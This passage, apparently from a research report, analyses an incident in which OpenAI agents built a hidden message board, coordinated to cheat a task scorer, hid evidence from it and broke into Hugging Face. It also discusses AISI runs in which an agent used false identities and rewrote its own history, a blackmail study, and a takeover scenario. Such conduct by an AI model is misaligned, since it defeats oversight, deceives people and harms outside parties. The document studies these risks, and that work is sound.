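OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's address, including some from the first set.

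With the larger set, an assistant traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them. It traced six more to an agent but not to an action, and failed to trace one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Still, this result makes it unlikely that a large group of agents is missing from the data altogether.

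The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Errors of a minute or two hardly matter for the growth of the attack, but they can reverse the order of two inventions. (The tests also favoured stretches with many clock readings, so errors elsewhere may be larger.)

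### Twelve searches by a classifier

GPT-5.6 Sol searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including helping peers, deleting messages, tampering with transcripts and alerting humans. It explained what was happening in each match and rated its importance or interest from 1 to 5. Other assistants then summarised the top-rated matches and some random ones.

The investigators hardly had time to read the results of the two searches most relevant to norms, which were for large joint projects and for team structures. Their account of holds and vetoes therefore depends heavily on individual cases. The ratings probably influenced which cases they saw, since an agent that angrily vetoes another is more interesting than 50 agents that see a hold and leave the file alone. Measuring compliance would require listing every hold, finding the agents that read it, and counting how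 many changed the file anyway.

A classifier can also miss real cases or flag false ones. The search for faked tool results returned 96 transcripts but missed the one in which PHASEONE10841 faked a result. In the search for attempts to alert humans, at least four of the ten matches were wrong.

Researchers can estimate such errors by having people label some of the same material. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had two people independently label 52 remarks from agents' discussions. Their agreement was 0.898 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini eight of the labelled remarks as examples, and its agreement with the human labels on the other 44 was 0.842. They used it to label the rest of the remarks only after this check. Wijk and colleagues checked some of their classifier's output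 by hand but report no comparable figure.

The choice of labels can matter as much as their accuracy. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a person would take to do the longest tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the result was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

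### The analyst and the terms of access

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because some of the agents in the attack ran on it. It may reason in similar ways to them, and the investigators can't rule out that it lied to them, although they noticed no case of this. They did catch ordinary mistakes, such as one assistant leaving a lot of data out of a graph and another making up differences between two sets of transcripts. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says the analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

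If an agent writes that it is waiting for "team B", an assistant that takes this at face value will report that a team B exists, and the group may look more organised than it was. A second model from another company might make different mistakes, and people could then check the points where the two disagree.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour. It could redact non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they note every other redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting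 outside investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

These terms were looser than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the whole text. OpenAI's November terms with Apollo Research go further in one respect. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

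The missing information about training is the most serious gap for anyone studying norms, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the agents' helpfulness came from their training and how much was a response to the situation.

### Nine agents out of thirty

Sampling error is easier to handle than credulous assistants because researchers can calculate it. For example, nine agents in a random sample of 30, or 30%, had work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Another sample of 30 could have given a different figure, so the estimate is reported as a range of 17 to 48%.

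If the true share is *p*, the results of such samples have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. The 95% interval consists of every *p* that would make a result of 30% unsurprising in this sense:

|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30)

The limits are 16.7% and 47.9%. At the lower limit, for example, the standard deviation is 6.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.3 points, the distance from 16.7% to 30%.

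Sampling four times as many transcripts, 120 in total, with the same result would have narrowed the interval to between 22.5% and 38.7%, about half its original width. The investigators had enough transcripts to do this.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which 30 transcripts were chosen, and assumes the assistants judged each one correctly. If they found nine cases but missed a quarter of the real ones, the true count would be 12, or 40% of the sample, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

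### One board is one observation

The interval also applies only to the July board. If PHASEONE[big] had crashed on its first morning, the share of agents with work traceable to it would have been close to zero, no matter how many transcripts anyone sampled. Another group of 1,200 agents might have had no dominant coordinator, or one that told everyone to stop cheating.

The July agents read each other's messages, so what one of them did affected what hundreds of others did. Statisticians describe the resemblance within groups with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if agents on the same board are no more alike than agents on different boards, and 1 if all agents on a board behave identically. If several boards have *m* agents each and *n* agents in total, they provide as much information about agents in general as

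*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. The table applies this to 1,200 agents, with invented values of ρ:

| ρ | One board of 1,200 | Forty boards of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 930 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 77 |

If agents on the same board resemble each other even slightly, the single board provides only as much information as a few dozen independent agents. Estimating ρ, the degree of resemblance, requires comparing multiple boards. For a question about the group as a whole, such as whether a coordinator emerges, the July board provides only one observation.

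Agents have also used a few other shared boards. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) reconstructs an episode in which OpenAI agents coordinated on a public German wiki between 24 May and 2 July. He estimates that it involved about 876 runs (95% interval 784 to 1,008). At the UK AI Security Institute, agents left each other instructions in a code repository. These cases aren't clean repetitions of the July episode, because the tasks and channels differed and some of the agents had related training.

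### An experiment with many boards

A controlled experiment would need many boards that cannot influence each other. Agents could work without internet access on harmless tasks, such as repairing small programs that share a test server. Researchers could make a task impossible by giving it two tests that cannot both pass. Agents should be able to report such a task and end their run, so that cheating isn't the only alternative to failure.

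The researchers would then vary four features independently:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | None | Agents can read and post |
| Budgets | All equal | Same total, but a few agents have far more |
| Models | Copies of one model | Half from each of two models |
| Impossible tasks | None | 80% |

Changing the features independently gives 16 combinations. Ten boards of 30 agents for each combination would require 160 boards and 4,800 agents. Independent changes matter because the features occurred together in July, so we can't tell from the record which of them produced the coordinators.

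Boards without a channel provide a baseline for the agents' work, but they can't develop holds or vetoes. That leaves 80 boards for studying those norms, 40 with equal budgets and 40 with unequal ones. If a coordinator emerged on 30% of the equal-budget boards and 50% of the unequal-budget boards, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 21 points. The experiment would need about 90 boards in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

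Published studies are often much smaller. Muralidharan and colleagues used ten populations for each model and condition. They rightly treated each population, not each agent, as the unit when estimating their errors. With ten populations on each side of the comparison, the margin for the invented example would be 42 points. Ten can be enough if the effect is large or if averages vary little between populations.

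Comparisons between groups of different sizes need to account for how often each agent interacts. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 simple neural agents, which are not language models. Each interaction involved two agents, so an agent in a population of *N* had a 2/*N* chance of taking part. The study therefore gave every population the same number of interactions per agent. The larger populations took longer to develop shared conventions but reached about the same level. If all the populations had stopped after the same total number of interactions, the largest would have looked less capable of agreeing.

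### What to record for each norm

A count of messages labelled HOLD doesn't reveal whether a hold worked. Each norm needs a measure of what agents do, and a comparison with what they would have done without it:

| Norm | Outcome measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Message formats | Share of messages in the most common format | Boards that start with different formats |
| Helping | Budget spent on other agents' tasks | Recipients that can repay and recipients that can't |
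| Holds and ownership | Changes to a file by agents that read the hold | The same file with no hold |
| Vetoes | Share of proposals dropped | The same proposal with the veto hidden |
| Deference to coordinators | Share of assignments accepted | The same assignment from an unknown sender |
| Self-risking experiments | Share of requests accepted | Agents with good and poor chances of passing |
| Joining a project | Share of readers that join | The same news with different numbers of participants |

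The experiment should also record whether the group's tasks went better. Lütje found no robust positive association between coordination and documented progress in 510 groups of agents on the wiki. His data don't show which answers were correct, so coordination may still have helped, but agents that post many plans and vetoes don't necessarily get more done.

Researchers also can't tell a norm from a habit or a convenient arrangement by behaviour alone. In Muralidharan and colleagues' experiment, agents played a public goods game in which they could give up to 10 points a round. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent how much it thought was typical to give and how much was acceptable. These questions follow Bicchieri's account of norms, though the second leaves out what agents think others expect of them. Agents' later contributions moved towards both amounts, and slightly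 more towards the acceptable one.

Agents saw their earlier answers when they next decided how much to give, and being questioned raised their contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points in all four models. Researchers could avoid this effect by copying an agent mid-run, questioning the copy and then discarding it. The original would continue without seeing the question, an option that isn't available in studies of people.

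### Telling imitation from a common cause

Lütje's analysis shows how hard it is to identify imitation from records. He looked at newcomers to the wiki whose first page did not have the labels that other agents used to coordinate. Of those that adopted the labels, 40.2% had earlier requested another page that had them, compared with 31.7% of those that did not adopt them. He first took this as evidence that the labels had spread from agent to agent, but later withdrew the claim. An agent inclined to coordinate might open labelled pages and use the labels itself without having copied them. The log also records only what an agent requested, not whether it received the page or acted on it.

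An experiment can solve this problem by choosing at random what each board contains. Suppose every board has an overcrowded message list. An early message sets up a mailbox called SHELF on a third of the boards and one called DOCK on another third, while the rest have no mailbox. The agents have the same models, tasks and budgets on every board. If mailboxes arise only from common causes, they should be equally frequent on all the boards, and the name SHELF should be no more common where agents saw it than elsewhere.

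The idea of making a mailbox and the name given to it can also have different origins. If 60% of agents make a mailbox without an example and 75% make one with an example, the example raises the rate by only 15 percentage points. But on boards where the example is called SHELF, nearly all the mailboxes might have that name. A researcher who looked only at the names would greatly overestimate how much the idea depended on copying.

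The same approach could separate the effect of hearing that a method worked from the effect of hearing that others were using it, which July's messages combined. All agents would see the same evidence about the method, but some would read that five others had joined a project and some that 200 had. Any difference in how many joined would come from the reported number of participants.

To measure a single decision like this, researchers can show each agent a recorded board and have it post where no other agent will see it. To measure the eventual state of a group, they have to assign the versions to whole boards, because agents that see one version would otherwise pass it on to agents that see the other.

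An experiment may seem to show no effect because it was too small. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* judges similarity with equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a limit fixed in advance. For example, researchers could call imitation negligible only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lay within five points of zero.

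### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The transcripts include what agents wrote to themselves before they acted, a kind of record that studies of people rarely have. This record is most convincing when the reasoning is specific and the action follows from it, as when 49903 weighed up its trip-wire and then deleted it. An observer who saw only the deletion could have attributed it to a technical fault.

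An agent's omissions are harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, but the result gives reason to doubt that the July agents' stated reasons for joining the attack are complete.

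Agents also do not always do what they plan. Lütje cites work by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents agreed in writing to collude and then did not follow the plan. KAM1196A, too, may never have run the experiment it agreed to.

Researchers could better test which motives mattered by restarting many copies of KAM1196A from just before its decision and removing one of its three reasons at a time: the promise, the value of the information to others, or the belief that it was poisoned. If 80% of copies accepted with all three reasons and 78% accepted without the reminder of the promise, the promise would have mattered little, however prominent it was in the reasoning. If only 20% accepted after learning that they were not poisoned, the belief that they were poisoned would have been decisive.

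Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the July agents, because the company has withdrawn the internal model from use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wants after serious incidents, including running the models involved, reproducing their behaviour in similar situations and searching their training data. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes, which could show where a motive came from and whether it mattered.

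### Agents that suspect a test

Any experiment on norms has the problem that agents may recognise it as an experiment. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it, and told it to first consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of cases where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of cases where it concluded the situation was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

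The July agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and many responded by looking for ways to hide their cheating from it. Agents on the German wiki also described themselves as subjects of a benchmark. Lütje found 537 revisions in which they wrote about their own runs ending, but none in which they discussed whether their actions were allowed.

Agents that suspect a test can therefore change their behaviour in either direction, depending on what they think the test rewards. An experiment on norms should vary this expectation too, by telling agents on some boards that only the result counts and agents on others that people will review how they worked together. If agents used holds and vetoes only on the boards where they expected a review, this would be better evidence of how they behave for an audience than of how they organise themselves without one.

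## Which conditions produce these norms

Until somebody runs an experiment with many separate boards, the best evidence about causes comes from comparing groups of agents that have already shared a workspace. These groups differed in whether they found a channel themselves or were given one, whether the agents faced the same obstacle, how long they ran, how many models they ran on, and what was at stake. No two groups differed in only one of these ways, so comparing them can show that a condition isn't necessary, but not how much it contributes.

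### The first notes

OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes because they were missing files. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the software repository and failed, but accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, an agent left the first deliberate note, asking for a file. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file.

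The agents could leave notes without breaking into anything, because the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing software also let them write to the repository. The notes soon helped them do things they were not allowed to do. By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet, partly by using information that others had posted.

In the 26 June transcript that mentions a coordinator, the author also noticed that agents "doing different tasks" had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. Agents with different tasks were therefore trying to help one another before the July board existed, and this can't have depended on PHASEONE[big] or the other agents that later became prominent.

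### Another developer's model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations:

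| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by a security company, one agent wrote rules of engagement instructing the others to be careful with a shared limit on requests to an outside service and to share any solutions they found.

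Those rules resemble two norms from the July board, restraint in using a common resource and a duty to share discoveries. The later agents used the accounts, which shows that they read the instructions, but not that they felt bound by the rules or expected others to be.

Most of the agents that misbehaved ran on Mythos 5, which Anthropic developed, so leaving messages for other agents is probably not specific to OpenAI's training. However, Mythos 5 may be less consistently prone to such behaviour than the table suggests. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents used what earlier ones had left. If that agent had given up early, the number for Mythos 5 might have been much lower.

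### Groups that received a channel

Emergence AI, a company in New York, gave its agents a place to talk from the start. *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), an article in Shaastra, a magazine from the university IIT Madras, describes the company's five simulated worlds of ten agents each. The agents could hold town hall meetings, use a currency and form governments. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The simulation ran for two weeks.

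Society broke down in all but one of the worlds. In one that broke down, the agents turned to crime within days, set fire to a virtual police station and died out. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude stayed honest in their own world but behaved differently in the mixed world. Deepak Akkil, who built the worlds, says behaviour spread from agent to agent. An agent that received a hug tended to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread the same way.

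If the mixed world divided its ten places about evenly, it had only two or three Claude agents. There was also only one world of each kind, so an early crime in the mixed world could have affected everything that followed. But most of the worlds fell apart even though the agents had an obvious way to agree on rules and their survival was at stake, so those two conditions are not enough to produce norms that hold a group together.

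AI Village, run by the British non-profit AI Digest, has continued for much longer. Its 15 agents run on various models, and each has its own computer. After every session, each agent writes a summary in a document it uses as long-term memory. While the agents were testing a video game they had built together, one running on a GPT model struggled to level up. A DeepSeek agent responded impatiently, putting itself in charge and demanding a status report every 30 seconds.

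The DeepSeek agent is a useful comparison with PHASEONE[big] because it took charge even though its group ran on various models and its task was possible. So an agent can claim the role of coordinator without sharing a model with the others or facing an impossible task. The anecdote doesn't show whether the other agents accept such a claim.

The table sets these groups beside the July board and the team that wrote a compiler:

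| Group | Channel | Obstacle | Models | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards of May and June | Found by the agents | Missing files and, later, cyber tasks | OpenAI models | Requests, help across tasks, an apparent coordinator |
| July board | Found by the agents | Mostly tasks nobody had solved | Mainly one, some GPT-5.6 Sol | All the norms described so far |
| AISI runs | Found by the agents | A hard challenge, sometimes apparently impossible | Mostly Mythos 5 among those that misbehaved | Shared accounts and instructions, proposed rules |
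| Emergence AI's worlds | Provided | Survival | One model in four worlds, four in the fifth | Governments, crime, imitation |
| AI Village | Provided | Ordinary projects | Several | Cooperation, delegation, a self-appointed taskmaster |
| Compiler team | Provided | A large job that could be done | One | Claims on tasks, no coordinator |

The agents in the three groups that weren't supposed to have a channel looked for one. Something must have made them look, so the channel can't fully explain the norms.

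### Why stuck agents look for company

The obstacle is a good candidate. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the July board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this difference comes from how long the agents run. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, perhaps before it has noticed the other agents. An agent that can't solve its task keeps looking until its budget runs out. Because the obstacle also makes the run longer, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

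However, getting stuck did not always lead agents to use the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and 22% had unsolved tasks, about 4,400 were stuck, but only about 1,200 used the board. If there were more, the share of stuck agents that used it would be even smaller. Many stuck agents probably ran out of budget before they found it.

AISI also found that agents behaved worse when they believed their task was impossible, but that this belief did not fully explain their behavior. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to conclude wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules. In other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed.

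A channel between agents can make an obstacle more dangerous. *Emergent cyber behavior*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, describes a feedback loop between two stuck agents. One may have instructions not to finish until the job is done, while the other keeps running into permission errors. Each then pushes the other to try something else. An agent working alone might have given up at the same point. On the July board, hundreds of agents could push each other this way, and every failed attempt gave the rest a reason to propose something more ambitious.

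OpenAI similarly attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. That combination may rarely occur on the scale seen in July, but agents have repeatedly improvised channels. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to do this since at least May. The agents on the German wiki and at AISI did something similar on public websites.

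### Rewards for passing

Training may have taught the agents that how they passed a task didn't matter. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, using only test inputs and comparisons of the results. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored and submitted a copy of it. It received a positive reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI's later reviews found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the incident.

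Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that gave it no way to set the time. It eventually took control of the computer and changed the time from there. An agent with this kind of training has learned to work around missing tools, and could easily go on to use a software repository to exchange messages.

This explains asking for help better than it explains giving it. Suppose an agent in training posts a question, gets a useful answer and passes. The reward strengthens what that agent did, which was to ask and to use the reply. The agent that answered used up some of its own budget and gained nothing towards its score. Rewards for using a board should therefore produce many questions and few answers, unless something else encourages agents to answer. (The same model learns from all the runs, but training would still have no direct reason to strengthen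 the answering.)

An agent's working environment also strongly affects whether it breaks rules. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. It is unclear which part of that set-up was responsible, and the test measured intrusions, not cooperation. But it shows that a model can behave differently in different settings despite the same training.

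### Likeness and collaboration training

Agents do not need to be copies of one another to cooperate, since mixed groups also cooperate. AI Village's agents mostly cooperate, although they run on several models. Behaviour also spread between agents in Emergence AI's worlds, and the July board had agents from two OpenAI models. Similarity may still have made the July messages easier to follow.

Prasenjit Dey of Emergence AI is more worried about mixed groups. He points out in Shaastra that companies will combine agents from different developers, some of them less tested than others. If behaviour spreads as Akkil describes, testing an agent among its own copies may give a false sense of security. For example, the Claude agents stayed honest in their own world, but they might not in a mixed group.

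Training to collaborate remains the best available explanation for why the July agents helped others without getting anything in return, but it doesn't explain every group. The AISI agents that left instructions for others had not been through OpenAI's training, and Anthropic may or may not have trained Mythos 5 in a similar way. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people asking strangers for help and receiving it.

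Besides its collaboration training, the internal model had the advantage of having trained while the earlier board existed, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. An agent could have learned from the board that other agents were often nearby and that a shared service was a good place to look for them, without becoming any more generous. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need a model that had learned to collaborate but had never trained with access to an improvised board.

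### What should happen when a cause is removed

If an explanation is right, removing the cause should change some behaviours and leave others alone. These are predictions, not results:

| Cause removed | What should change | What should stay much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | No holds, vetoes or coordinators | Cheating by single agents, and attempts to find a new channel |
| Impossible tasks | Far fewer agents looking for others, no large project against the scorer | Dividing up work that can be done |
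| Reward for passing by any route | Fewer improvised channels and break-ins | Help within permitted teams |
| Likeness between agents | Longer messages, more misunderstandings, fewer agents choosing the same job | Help, if the messages are clear |
| Training to collaborate | Less help without return | Requests and trades |

OpenAI partly tested the top row before it restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Besides erasing the messages, it withdrew the shared login from new work and limited the kinds of request that agents could send to the repository. Agents on the earlier board had written messages in files, but the July agents created folders and wrote messages in the folder names. Some were communicating again about 20 hours after the first July run began.

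This was a weak test because the agents could still reach a common service. Full separation would have prevented the July board, but it is difficult because agents need software and data to do their work, and they can use almost anything they can all change to pass messages. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the agents cooperated merely because a board was available.

The other rows suggest easier measures that could work alongside separation. Developers can check that tasks have solutions, let agents report the ones that don't, and stop rewarding answers obtained by forbidden means. AISI plans to check that its tasks are solvable by the intended route, restrict internet access, and monitor tests while they run. Making agents less willing to help each other would be less attractive, because people want them to do so on legitimate projects.

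### Which signs come first

The July board gives a rough idea of the order in which such behaviours appear. The table lists the earliest dated cases that Wijk and colleagues describe. There may be earlier ones, and many of the times are reconstructions.

| Sign | Earliest dated case | Hours after the board opened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared message format | Night of 8 July | About 1 |
| Assignment from the main coordinator | 09:41 on 9 July | 11 |
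| Agent recruited for a self-risking experiment | During 9 July | Less than 24 |
| Message using the word HOLD | 21:13 on 9 July | 22 |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 04:40 on 11 July | 54 |
| Public key for signing messages | 07:33 on 13 July | 105 |

The format came first, as one would expect, since agents can't assign work or post holds until they can recognise each other's messages. The next three signs all appeared within a day, so their order may mean little. Signatures came last because the problem they solved didn't exist until agents were acting on each other's orders.

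All the early signs appeared at least 30 hours before the intrusion, so a person reading the board would have had time to stop the runs. But the delay probably depends on the number of agents and their goals, so another group could move much faster.

The meaning of a sign of coordination also depends on whether the agents are allowed to communicate. If they are supposed to be isolated, even one message addressed to another agent by name shows that the separation has failed. In an authorised team, agreeing on formats, claiming tasks and assigning work are part of the job. A more worrying sign there would be an agent assigning work that the team's task doesn't require, or asking another agent to ruin the task it was given.

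Most of the alarms in these cases responded to what agents did to computers rather than what they wrote to each other. At OpenAI, a security tool noticed agents scanning the network on 27 June, the repository failed on 4 July, and a tool picked up unusual account activity on 19 July. AISI noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, three days after the agents' activity began.

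There was at least one exception. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. But OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand how important the communication was. Detecting a sign is of little use unless the people who see it recognise what it is and pass it on to someone who can act.

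### How close July was to a loss of control

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, compares the July incident with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or look at an answer file. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she feels that the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to AI systems taking over, starting with the company that runs them.

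In the remaining steps she describes, agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. The company would keep supplying computing power and developing better models, which the hidden group could recruit or try to make loyal to itself. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of future models. If governments and armed forces had also come to depend on those models by then, the group might be able to take power.

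Cotra expects that the most advanced agents will probably be able to start such an operation within about six months, or by early 2027. Her forecast is about the first step, though some readers took it to mean that a takeover itself could happen in that time. She also says that another jump as large as the last one could make agents want to take that step. Her "more than halfway" is harder to assess because there is no agreed scale for the distance between editing a test and seizing a company.

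One reply to Cotra is that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Communicating, hiding information and influencing a scorer would all help them do that, so we need not assume they wanted power or independence. The record largely supports this reply. The agents' main projects on the board were aimed at the scorer or at tools for reaching it, and they tried to hide evidence mainly from an automatic program, not from people.

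The reply less easily explains why some agents helped others at their own expense. An agent that cared only about its own task would not have left a trip-wire whose report it could never read. But caring about other agents' tasks is much less than wanting to control a company, and training to collaborate could explain why agents care about each other's tasks.

The behaviour can be unsafe even when the motive is innocent. Agents may set up a hidden operation only because they need one to complete their tasks. A group can also persist without any of its members planning for it to. The July projects outlasted the agents that began them because newcomers inherited notes, tools and credentials. On 19 July, agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to break further into OpenAI's systems.

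The largest gap in Cotra's path is concealment from people. She acknowledges that the July agents weren't trying very hard to be secretive, but thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on human investigators. The AISI case supports her concern. In its most serious run, an agent created false identities to persuade a person to accept malicious code in a public project. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

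That agent was deceiving people, but it was not leading hundreds of other agents. The July agents were numerous and organised, but made little effort to hide from people. Cotra's scenario requires deception and large-scale organisation together, along with enough skill to avoid being caught. The agent at AISI lacked that skill, since a human maintainer recognised the malicious code and rejected it.
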